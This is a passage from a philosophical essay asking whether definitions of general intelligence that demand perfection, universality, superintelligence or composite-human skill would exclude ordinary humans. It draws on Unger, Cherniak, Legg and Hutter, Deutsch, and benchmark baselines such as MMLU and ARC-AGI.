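The best way to defend requiring perfection is to accept all of this evidence and conclude that humans are not, strictly speaking, generally intelligent. This defense draws on the work of the philosopher Peter Unger, who argued in 1971 that some words, which he called absolute terms, apply only to things that reach a limit. As Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"* (2013) summarizes the argument, "flat" means not at all bumpy. Every real surface has some bumps, if only microscopic ones, so no real surface is flat. People call a road flat because it is close enough to flat for driving. Unger thought that "certain" works the same way. Someone is certain of something only if she has no doubt at all, but some doubt is always possible. Since he also held that knowledge requires certainty, he concluded that people know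 hardly anything.

Someone could similarly argue that the term "general intelligence" strictly applies only to a mind that never fails, and that people apply it to one another loosely, as they apply "flat" to roads. Pointing to a bus driver as a clear case would not refute this, because Unger expects people to talk as they do but thinks that what they say is false.

David Lewis replied in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) that standards of precision shift during a conversation. "The pavement is flat" is true by the standards of two people looking for somewhere to skate. If Unger joins them and remarks that a desk is flatter, he makes small bumps relevant, which raises the standards so that the pavement no longer counts as flat. This doesn't show that the skaters said anything false, because the lower standards applied when they spoke.

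If "generally intelligent" worked this way, one could truly say at the bus stop that the driver is generally intelligent, and truly deny it in a seminar on the selection task. But one couldn't judge a machine by the seminar's standard and the driver by the bus stop's, and then conclude that she has something the machine lacks. Unger's own view doesn't support that comparison either. If nothing is flat, then neither a field nor a billiard table is flat, and to distinguish them one has to ask which is closer to being flat.

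Unger later changed his mind about how much his argument proved. According to Whereof One Can Speak's *Philosophical Relativity by Peter Unger*, he decided there was no right answer to whether such words have one strict meaning or a meaning that varies with context. If so, someone could permissibly read "generally intelligent" as requiring perfection but couldn't show that other people are misusing the term.

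But his more basic problem is that "intelligent" doesn't seem to be an absolute term. If a desk is flatter than a road, the road must have some bumps, so by Unger's test it isn't really flat. But Marie Curie could be more intelligent than her neighbour even if her neighbour was intelligent too. "Intelligent" is like "tall". No height makes a person perfectly tall, and "perfectly intelligent" is hard to make sense of for the same reason.

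"General" is a better candidate for an absolute term. Mathematicians call a proof completely general only if it covers every case. But a hospital can be general and still send some patients elsewhere. Even if "general" were an absolute term, it would require complete breadth rather than perfect performance, because it describes the range of tasks and not how well they are done. Unger's argument therefore better supports the view that general intelligence requires universality than the view that it requires perfection.

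### Cherniak on ideal rationality

Christopher Cherniak made a parallel argument about rationality in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Philosophers and economists often imagine an ideally rational agent, who draws every conclusion that follows from her beliefs and never holds contradictory beliefs. Cherniak pointed out that no human could do this. A truth table can test whether a set of beliefs is consistent by listing every possible combination of truth and falsity. For n independent propositions the table has 2ⁿ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ for 138 propositions. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even after running for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would not have finished. Faster methods work in many cases, but no known method is fast in all of them, and an ordinary adult has far more than 138 beliefs.

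Cherniak rejected the requirement that a rational agent be ideally rational, because no human would meet it. He proposed instead that a rational agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that are appropriate given her beliefs and desires. Some inferences are still required because someone who claimed to believe that it was raining, and that rain would ruin her hat, but who drew no conclusions from this or from anything else, would not really have beliefs.

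Cherniak's argument is in one way stronger than the exclusion argument. The exclusion argument depends on the assumption that ordinary humans have general intelligence, and someone might think that better minds could meet a stricter definition. Cherniak's calculation applies to anything with limited time and memory, including any machine we could build. But "some inferences" is vague, and he doesn't say exactly how many. A definition that requires reliability has the same difficulty, since it must specify how reliable a system has to be, and at what.

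### Confabulation

The sharpest disagreement about how reliable a generally intelligent system must be concerns confabulation, which means filling gaps in knowledge with false statements, often with complete confidence. When language models do this, people usually call it hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confabulation from semantic illusion, in which the answer is wrong even though the relevant knowledge is present. Humans are prone to both. In a well-known semantic illusion, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark.

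Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models hallucinate by pointing out that humans have false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions, "often asserting them confidently", as quoted at Daily Nous. This is a good reply to the view that any confabulation rules out general intelligence, but it is not enough to answer the objection that language models confabulate too much. Everyone has forgotten an appointment, but a person who forgot most of them would have a memory problem.

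Elisa Freschi, also at Daily Nous, objects that a language model picks the wrong statistical correlate, and so can make mistakes completely different from those humans make. Models certainly make some such mistakes, but the difference is not general. Studdiford and Lupyan put their scenarios to 46 language models, which tended to fail where people failed. For the model that best fitted the human answers, the correlation across types of question was 0.89. Two of the strongest models scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, and resembled people less because they avoided common human mistakes. In any case, a critic who objects to the kind of mistake a machine makes is not demanding perfection. The critic is demanding similarity to humans, unless the strange mistakes reveal that the machine lacks some ability.

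The commenter nikolasdi raises a more serious objection in the same discussion. If you ask a philosophy professor specific questions, she can tell you roughly where her knowledge is weak, and her warnings will probably match her actual errors. He thinks a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. He gives no measurements, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a related experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the prompt flagged the uncertainty.

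This ability matters in practice even when two people are equally accurate. Suppose two advisers each answer 100 questions and get 10 wrong. One marks 15 of her answers as doubtful, including 9 of her 10 mistakes. A client who ignores the doubtful answers is left with 85, of which 84 are right, or about 99%. The other adviser sounds equally sure of everything, so his client has to accept an error rate of 10% or check all 100 answers.

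The human evidence only partly supports nikolasdi. Drouin and colleagues report that people in the mall experiments were less confident in their false memories than in their true ones, and remembered them less clearly. But people who misremember word lists are often very confident, and some of Studdiford and Lupyan's participants argued for their mistakes. So people can often tell where their knowledge is weak, but they miss many of their own errors. A definition can require that much self-knowledge without excluding ordinary humans, but not much more. It is less clear whether a definition should require even that much, because some people with Korsakoff's syndrome confabulate about their own past without realizing it, and they may still have general intelligence.

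### How much reliability a definition may require

A definition can still require reliability at a level that ordinary humans reach, but this level varies so much between tasks that a single figure would be a poor threshold. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, people were right 92% of the time about simple changes of state, such as soup warming on a stove that someone has turned on, but only 58% of the time about whether a nearby object was still to the north of somebody who had turned around. If a definition required 75% on the whole test, the average participant would fail. It would be better to compare a system with people task by task, using tasks representative of what people ordinarily have to think about. The selection task is not representative, and neither are scenarios written so that an obvious association suggests the wrong answer. Most adults would do much better on a random sample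 of the judgements they make in a week than on tasks like these.

The same limit applies to the criteria that Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose, including reliability under uncertainty and resistance to systematic failure. They regard these criteria as part of the original idea of AGI. If resistance to systematic failure means having no systematic failures, ordinary humans don't meet the criterion, and the exclusion argument rules it out. People repeat their mistakes when they see a question again, and participants in card-selection experiments have been turning over the wrong card for half a century. If resistance means that such failures are not so common or severe that they spoil most of what a system does, ordinary humans meet the criterion, and a definition may include it.

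## Whether general intelligence can require universality

Chen and colleagues also reject universality as a requirement, because no individual can do every cognitive task. This is a good reason not to require mastery of everything, but people who call intelligence universal often mean something weaker. They may mean competence in every area humans care about, or the ability to learn any task given enough time, memory and data, or the ability to carry out any procedure that a computer could.

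Whether an ordinary human has any of these abilities depends partly on idealisation, which means ignoring some of a thing's actual limits, as physicists do when they ignore friction. For example, an adult who could not learn Mandarin, surgery and the cello in a normal lifetime might learn them all if they lived three times as long.

### Mastery of every task

No human has mastered every task, and even an idealised human couldn't, because nothing could. Some tasks are beyond every possible computer program. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the example of the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Even a single case can be very hard. Take a program that checks the odd numbers one by one and stops if it finds one that equals the sum of its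 smaller divisors. It will stop only if an odd perfect number exists, and whether one does is a very old question in mathematics.

Other tasks can be mastered one at a time but not together. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe a game of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note if she says yes and loses it if she says no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player will say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who does. A second game could be the same except that he shoots anyone who says no to the thirteenth note. The first twelve rounds give the player no way to tell which game she is in. Either answer in the thirteenth round would kill her in one of the two games, and tossing a coin would risk death in both. So no player, however intelligent, can master both games.

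Majumdar concludes that universal problem-solving is either impossible or empty as a definition. If the class of tasks is unrestricted, nothing can solve them all. If the class is restricted until some system can, that system qualifies only because of the restriction, and "universal" just means competent within a limited domain. Majumdar is right that nothing could meet the unrestricted definition, but a restricted one need not be empty. "Can do most of what adults do in an ordinary week" isn't a universal requirement, but we still learn a good deal about a system from whether it meets it, since no chess program does.

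### Competence in every area

A weaker requirement is competence, rather than mastery, in every area that humans care about. How many people meet it depends heavily on the number of areas and on how strongly competence in one correlates with competence in another.

Suppose there are ten areas and 80% of adults are competent in each. If the same 80% are competent in everything, then 80% of adults meet the requirement. If competence in one area is independent of competence in the others, the share is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The real share is in between because skills are positively correlated, a pattern the g factor summarizes. If people who were good at one thing were usually bad at another, the share could be below 11%, or even zero, because everyone could fail in at least one area.

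With fifty areas the range becomes enormous. The middle row below assumes normally distributed skills with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

| How competences are related | Competent in all ten areas | Competent in all fifty areas |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 0.0014%, or 1 in 70,000 |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 38% | 17% |
| Fully overlapping | 80% | 80% |

So even if most adults meet a requirement in each area, most can still fail to meet it in all of them. Dividing the same areas more finely also makes the full requirement harder to meet, even though people's abilities stay the same.

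Requiring competence in *most* areas largely avoids this problem. If skills are independent, 88% of adults are competent in at least seven areas out of ten, and 97% are competent in at least thirty-five out of fifty. This supports the informal definition that Chen and colleagues start from, which requires the ability to do *almost* all human cognitive tasks. Without "almost", the definition would become stricter with every area added to the list.

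In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) nevertheless argues that a machine with general intelligence must cover the full range of human problem solving, though it need not solve problems the way people do. He takes this standard from a 1958 speech in which Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would come to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

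Roitblat's reason is that AI has mostly succeeded on well-structured problems, which, like chess, have a fixed set of moves and a definite test of success. Many problems people face have neither. Before anyone could protect Venice from flooding, for example, somebody had to decide whether to raise the city, build a barrier across the entrance to the lagoon or try to slow climate change. Roitblat argues that people usually do this work for the machine, and that a machine is not generally intelligent if it can only solve problems that people have already structured for it.

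He adds that some problems require an insight. If two opposite corners, which are always the same colour, are cut off a 64-square chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two squares cannot cover the remaining 62. A domino always covers one square of each colour, and the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This reasoning works for a board of any size, whereas trying out arrangements could take a very long time and would have to be repeated for each size.

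This is a good argument for requiring several kinds of problem-solving, but a weaker one for requiring Simon's whole range. Only a group of experts could cover everything to which the human mind has been applied. Roitblat concedes that it may be too much to expect a machine to deal with the world's largest problems, and says that ordinary humans face similar problems on a smaller scale every day. For example, a family deciding whether an elderly father can go on living alone has no fixed set of moves and may never know whether it chose well. Ordinary adults handle such problems tolerably well, so a definition can require that ability without excluding them.

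General intelligence can't require everything on Roitblat's list, though. Plenty of adults would never think of the colours on the chessboard. The list also includes problems that engineers had to solve to build AI systems, such as how to train a neural network with many layers, and hardly any adult could have solved those.

### Generality without mastery

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a way to measure generality without counting areas. As described earlier, they plot an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against difficulty, h, and call the area under the curve, Ψ, its capability. To get from the curve to a number for generality, they first calculate

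M = ∫h·ψ(h)dh,

which is large when many of the agent's successes are on difficult tasks. They then define the *spread* of the curve as S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality as Γ = 1/S.

If an agent solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and nothing harder, then M = Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If an agent with the same capability misses some easy tasks and solves some harder ones, M is larger, which increases the spread and lowers generality.

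The calculator and the child from the earlier example both had a capability of 1. The child solved everything up to difficulty 1, so M = 0.5, S = √(1 − 1) = 0 and her generality is infinite. The calculator solved a tenth of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10, so M = 0.1 × 50 = 5, S = √(10 − 1) = 3 and its generality is 1/3. By this measure the child is perfectly general, although her abilities are universal only up to a low level of difficulty.

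Real people's results are less regular than this child's. In one experiment, 496 people tried 23 mazes of varying difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for someone who does equally well at every difficulty. The average was 0.31, and 13% of participants scored below 0, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. In another test, 48 people completed series of letters such as "a, d, g, j" and averaged 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well on some of the hard series, but were less general than most of the people because they failed easy series with a different kind of pattern. On a different benchmark, however, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

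Each of these tests used one kind of puzzle, so none of them measured people's generality across all cognitive tasks. But if people aren't perfectly general even on mazes, they are unlikely to be so across all cognitive tasks. A definition that required perfect generality would therefore exclude ordinary humans. One that required moderate generality probably wouldn't, if the threshold were set after measuring some people.

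### Learning any task

Someone who can't do a task may still be able to learn it. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers modified it. So general intelligence may require the ability to learn any task, given enough time, memory and data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended a view like this against the AI researcher Yann LeCun in December 2025.

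How much this requires depends on what "enough" means. An actual adult has a few decades to learn and forgets most of what she reads, so there are many tasks she will never learn. For instance, she couldn't learn to repeat a thousand random digits after hearing them once, though she could with unlimited memory. But with unlimited memory and data, a notebook can also "learn" any task with finitely many situations, since someone can write down the right response to each. Such a notebook is Maudlin's look-up table again, which isn't intelligent. So the requirement excludes everybody unless we ignore some of a person's limits, but if we ignore too many, it includes notebooks.

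A sensible version would keep the person's way of learning fixed and give her a longer life and a better memory. She might then learn most things that any human has learned. Nobody knows whether she could learn everything, because nobody has lived long enough to test it.

Majumdar makes a more general objection, based on the No Free Lunch theorem, versions of which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. The theorem concerns a learner that sees the right answers for some inputs and has to predict the answers for the rest. There are finitely many inputs and k possible answers, and a "problem" is any way of assigning an answer to each input. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learner's accuracy on the inputs it has *not* seen is 1/k.

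If each of four switches may or may not turn on a lamp, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible wirings. You try three switches, and all three work. Only two wirings fit this result, and the fourth switch works in only one of them. If you predict that it will work, you are right in one of the two. Someone who predicts that it will fail, because the first three worked, is also right in one. The same is true whatever the first three switches do, so the two of you do equally well on average across all sixteen wirings.

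The theorem rules out one kind of universality. No learner, human or machine, is better than the others on an equally weighted average over all possible problems, so if general intelligence required being better on that average, nothing could have it.

But weighting all problems equally is a strange assumption, because it puts almost all the weight on problems with no pattern. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no problems with 1,024 possible inputs, and listing all the answers to one of them takes 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ computer programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one problem in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, can be described by such a program. Most of the problems people care about are in that minority because they have patterns. For example, buses follow routes, and a switch that worked yesterday usually works today.

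So the theorem doesn't prove that humans lack general intelligence or are no more general than a calculator. It also doesn't prove that some tasks can't be learned by anyone, since it concerns only inputs the learner hasn't seen, and someone with enough data may have seen them all.

Majumdar is right that how general a learner is depends on how one weights the tasks. He infers that calling a system AGI is undefined until one specifies the weights. That is true of an exact score, but people can agree on standard weights, just as they compare cars' fuel consumption using a standard mix of town and motorway driving. Majumdar's own definition requires adequate performance on all but a stated proportion of tasks, and he argues that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can make a system fail it. His proof doesn't establish this for a system that passes comfortably. If the definition allows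 failure on 10% of tasks and someone fails 3%, one would have to shift at least 7 percentage points of the weight onto tasks she fails to make her fail the definition.

### Legg and Hutter's scale

Legg and Hutter proposed weights that anyone could in principle apply to any agent in any environment. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

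Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and so defines the agent's goal.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
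- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every additional bit, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.
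- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's *universal intelligence*.

Suppose three environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and so weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A generalist that gets half the reward in each of the two simpler ones, and nothing in the third, scores about 0.078, which is 80 times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter think Deep Blue would score very low. It plays chess superbly, but chess is a fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the simpler ones. A crude program that only records which actions have earned reward would score higher.

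Universal intelligence is a scale with no pass mark, so it excludes nobody. Even an agent that acts at random gets a score. Legg and Hutter don't claim that humans would score especially well. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but human brains specialise in processing information from human senses. Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might do about as well as people overall.

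A definition that required the *maximum* score would exclude every human, given any natural choice of reference machine. A person would have to choose as well in every environment as AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that reaches the maximum. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Even AIXI has not mastered every task. In the game with the $10 notes, it would presumably say yes to the thirteenth note, and the questioner would shoot it.

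The choice of reference machine is a weakness of the scale. A program written for one universal computer will run on another with a translator, so changing machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small for reasonable machines, but a 100-bit translator can change the weight of an environment by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They acknowledge that changing machines can alter which of two agents scores higher. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice as "highly nontrivial". Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, reports that a suitable choice can make any software agent optimal.

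Easwaran raises the same difficulty in the discussion at Daily Nous. Some philosophers believe that one probability distribution over problems is objectively correct. Easwaran thinks that, without such a distribution, it is implausible that anything could be a universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. This is a good objection to treating the score as an objective measure of intelligence. It matters less for deciding whether ordinary humans have general intelligence, because nobody can calculate a person's score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that the measure is only a theoretical definition and can't be used directly to evaluate real agents.

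### Carrying out any computation

Ordinary humans come close to being universal in Turing's sense. Turing modelled his 1936 machines on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The person looks at one symbol at a time, consults a table of instructions, writes or erases something and moves on. Some universal machines have tables of fewer than thirty instructions, which an ordinary adult could follow. With enough paper and time, she could therefore carry out any procedure that a computer can.

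The idealisation is very large, however. It requires that she never run out of paper, die or leave a mistake uncorrected. If she took one step per second for fifty years, without sleeping, she would take about 1.6 billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. The laptop needs an idealisation too, since its memory is finite, but a much smaller one.

A definition could require this kind of universality without excluding ordinary humans, but we would learn little about their intelligence from it. Suppose our bus driver spends years working through a chess program by hand and eventually writes down a brilliant move. She need not know that the symbols have anything to do with chess. It would be odd to credit her with the program's skill, or to call her generally intelligent *because* she could follow its instructions.

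This fits Easwaran's doubt that Turing applied universality to intelligence as well as to computation. Easwaran thinks it natural to read Turing as holding that intelligence consists in behaving suitably in a range of circumstances, which usually requires speed. A universal machine is generally much slower than the machine it imitates, so it could be much less intelligent. The intelligence might also belong to the program rather than the machine running it. Easwaran suspects that much talk of general intelligence illegitimately mixes Turing's universal computation with whatever sort of intelligence humans have.

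His own, more modest view is that humans are clearly more general than thermostats and calculators, and probably more general than many animals. But he thinks the ranges of some animals, organisations and AI systems differ so much from the human range that neither they nor humans are more general.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch has tried to connect universal computation with human intelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argued that people are universal explainers, meaning that a person can in principle come to understand anything that can be explained. The claim is not about performance, so a universal explainer may be slow at arithmetic, hopeless at chess and ignorant of almost everything.

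Deutsch argues, roughly, that the human brain is a universal computer limited only by its speed and memory, and that people can overcome those limits with writing, computers and time. If aliens understood something that no human ever could, he reasons, the obstacle could not be speed or memory, since we could get more of both. But if thinking is a kind of computation, nothing else could be the obstacle. He concludes that believing in things whose explanations humans could never understand is no better than believing in the supernatural.

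He also thought that universality tends to arrive all at once. Roman numerals get clumsy as numbers grow and eventually need new symbols, but the digits 0 to 9 can express any whole number once a digit's position determines its value. Similarly, he thought that people didn't become able to explain first one subject and then another, and that no mind is only partly a universal explainer. On this view, Marie Curie and the bus driver are equally universal explainers who have used that ability differently.

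If Deutsch is right, this kind of universality does not exclude ordinary humans. The doubtful step in his argument is the one from computing to understanding. The bus driver's brain could in principle run the aliens' program, as it could run the chess program, but she might follow every instruction and still not understand what the aliens understand. To understand it, she would have to get there by her own way of forming and testing ideas. Deutsch needs that way of thinking to be universal too, and this doesn't follow from brains being universal computers. The history of science gives him some support, since some people have explained starlight, heredity and much else that baffled their ancestors, but it doesn't prove that everyone could explain everything. If an adult studies topology for years and gets nowhere, Deutsch has to put her failure down to lack of interest, poor teaching or too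 little time, and it is hard to check whether he is right.

The exclusion argument can't easily refute a definition that requires people to be universal explainers. One would have to show that something has an explanation ordinary humans could never understand, and it is hard to see how a human could show that. But this difficulty is also a reason not to adopt the definition. After watching a bus driver deal with an ordinary week, we can be confident that she has general intelligence without knowing whether she could understand everything that can be explained.

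## Whether general intelligence can require superintelligence, or skills that only a group has

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, which Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills.

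No human meets either definition, because the cleverest person alive can't far surpass her own intelligence and everyone else is less clever. Premise 4 of the exclusion argument, that ordinary humans lack what the definition requires, is therefore true here because of what the words mean, whereas judging how often people make mistakes took evidence about cards, word lists and cooling coffee. The exclusion argument is at its strongest here, since a definition of general intelligence that requires superintelligence excludes everybody and is wrong if even one person has general intelligence.

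The requirement would also make general intelligence depend on how capable other people are. Suppose a machine is much better than the best humans at everything, and then a new generation of people nearly matches it. The machine would stop being superintelligent, just as the tallest girl in a class stops being the tallest when a taller girl joins. But it would be strange to say that the machine had lost its general intelligence, since it can still do everything it could do before.

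Bostrom distinguishes general intelligence from superintelligence. In a piece for Edge, he described superintelligence as "a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains" in every significant cognitive domain. The part about outperforming human brains would be redundant if every general intelligence did so.

Few people openly say that general intelligence requires superintelligence. More often, definitions require a machine to do whatever "a human" can do, and readers can easily take this phrase to mean more than any one human can do.

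### What "a human" can do

Suppose there are three tasks: translating a letter from Polish, mending a lamp and filling in a tax return. Ann can translate the letter and mend the lamp, Ben can mend the lamp and fill in the tax return, and Cara can fill in the tax return and translate the letter. Each task has someone who can do it, but nobody can do all three. Together they score 100%, but each alone scores 67%.

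Logicians separate these claims by the order of "every" and "some". If C(x, t) means that person x can do task t, then

∀t ∃x C(x, t)

means that for every task, some person can do it, and

∃x ∀t C(x, t)

means that some person can do every task. If one person can do every task, then every task has somebody who can do it. The converse fails, just as every pupil in a school has a mother although no woman is the mother of them all.

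Requiring a machine to do "everything a human can do" can mean requiring it to do everything Ann can do, which is two tasks. It can also mean requiring every task that at least one human can do, which is all three. The second requirement compares the machine with a composite human, an imagined person with the combined skills of Ann, Ben and Cara. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds similar gaps in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

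A composite human also has no fixed level of ability. Suppose each person can solve 60% of a set of puzzles, independently of which ones other people can solve. Two people will solve 84% between them, five will solve 99%, and ten will solve 99.99%, while the average person still solves 60%. Real people tend to find the same puzzles hard, so the increase is slower in practice, but simply testing more people can still improve the composite human.

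A composite human is a list of things that different people did separately, not an actual group. If two people in ten know the right answer to a question, a group has to work out which two to believe, and may well choose wrongly. The composite human always gets the answer right, because we pick the successful member after seeing the results. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". He later allowed for a "collective superintelligence", which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many general domains. Such a system still differs from a composite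 human, because its members produce the performance together.

### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score people get on a test, which researchers compare with a machine's. Some baselines are averages over individuals, and others are the score of a composite human.

The language-model test MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has a baseline of each kind. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Online workers with no special training got 34.5% right, when guessing would get 25%. For experts, the researchers estimated 89.8%. Where the questions came from a real examination, such as the one for American medical licences, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, and elsewhere they made an educated guess. Their "expert" therefore knows as much medicine as a top medical candidate and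 as much law as a top law candidate. (The definition of AGI that Hendrycks and others proposed in 2025 expressly avoids combining people in this way.)

An actual expert would score much lower. Suppose a doctor scores 90% in five subjects close to medicine and does no better than the online workers in the other 52. She would average (5 × 90 + 52 × 34.5)/57, or about 39%. Most doctors surely know more than that about other subjects, but even with 60% in each of them, she would average only 63%. A machine could therefore score well above this doctor, at 75%, and still be well below the "expert".

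The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded and which runs the coloured-grid tests described earlier, also reports both kinds of baseline. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) listed human scores of 100% for a panel, where each task had been solved by at least two people, and 60% for the panel's average. A task needed only two solvers to be included, and nine or ten people tried each one on average, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*.

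Many tasks that most people can't solve still pass the two-solver rule. If ten people try a task independently, the chance that at least two of them solve it is as follows.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance that at least two of ten testers solve it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

So a task that only one person in five can solve is more likely than not to pass. Ann, Ben and Cara's three tasks would all pass too, because two people can do each task, even though no one can do all three.

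A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, objects that no individual achieved the 100% human score listed for ARC-AGI-2. The same row of the launch table gives 98% for the original test, ARC-AGI-1, which is what one tester scored. Another tester scored 97%, and between them the two solved every task. For the ARC-AGI-2 tasks on which the foundation ranks machines, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it, so the post's author puts the average person at 53% or lower. Chollet and colleagues give higher figures for the final set of tasks, 66% or 75% depending on the averaging method, though the post's author suspects that easier training tasks account for the 75%. By the post's last update, a version of Google's Gemini had scored 85%, above all of these averages but below the leaderboard's 100%, so whether it outperformed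 humans depends on which human figure is used.

People might have done better under other conditions. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones. According to the post, some tasks may also have more than one defensible answer, or need an idea that occurs to one competent person but not another. The 60% is therefore only a rough measure of what a typical person can do, but it does measure individuals rather than a group.

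ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claims that humans can solve 100% of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them, who had never seen it before, independently finished every level. Games that failed went back to their designers, so the selection guarantees the 100% figure.

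ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which the foundation deliberately made easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did, and in 15 of the 25 games most players failed. Even if the same people were best at every game, these results suggest that only about one person in seven could finish all 25. Some players may have given up too soon. Across all the games tested, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, though players had at least twenty.

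The foundation scores machines by comparing how many actions they take with a human baseline. The baseline was originally the second-best player at each level and is now the median player among those who finished the level. If the median player took 10 actions and a machine takes 20, the machine gets (10/20)² = 25% for the level. To score 100%, a machine has to finish every level of every game about as efficiently as the median finisher. The median excludes people who got stuck, and different people finish different games, so the standard is still that of a composite human. The foundation's paper also describes a more extreme composite, the "best first-run playthrough", which isn't used in the scoring. It combines the fewest actions anyone took on each level, even if different people took them.

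The two-solver rule is reasonable because a puzzle nobody can solve may be broken. *H-ARC* draws a stronger conclusion from a similar result. It reports that 98.8% of the original ARC tasks were solved by at least one person, and infers that human intelligence is in principle capable of the computations that any of them requires. That may well be true of humanity, but it doesn't follow that any one person could solve them all. *H-ARC* also predicts that the figure would rise if a thousand people tried each task instead of ten, as it should if it describes a composite of many people.

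ARC Prize calls real people "our only proof point of general intelligence", and so accepts the first premise of the exclusion argument. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Typical people meet this definition if "a human" means one typical person throughout. But if it means whoever learns each skill fastest, a machine has to learn languages as fast as a gifted linguist and the violin as fast as a prodigy. No human learns every skill that fast, so no human would have general intelligence.

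### Definitions based on work

Definitions of AGI that mention jobs usually compare a machine with a composite human too. The best-known one, from OpenAI's Charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024, *Unsocial Intelligence*).

Whether a person could meet the Charter's definition depends on what "humans" means. If it means the people who do each kind of work for a living, nobody could, because nobody outperforms the professionals in most occupations. A bus driver may drive better than most surgeons, but she won't outperform them at surgery. If it means typical adults, whatever their jobs, an unusually able and versatile person might outperform them at most work. A typical adult still couldn't, because she would have to outperform people just like herself. So the definition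 excludes ordinary humans on either reading.

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future, asks about "high-level machine intelligence". Aguilera Briones says this is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. No human worker could meet this standard. If "human workers" means all of them, a worker would have to outperform herself. If it means typical ones, she would have to do every job, including surgery and translation, better than the typical person in that job, and charge less.

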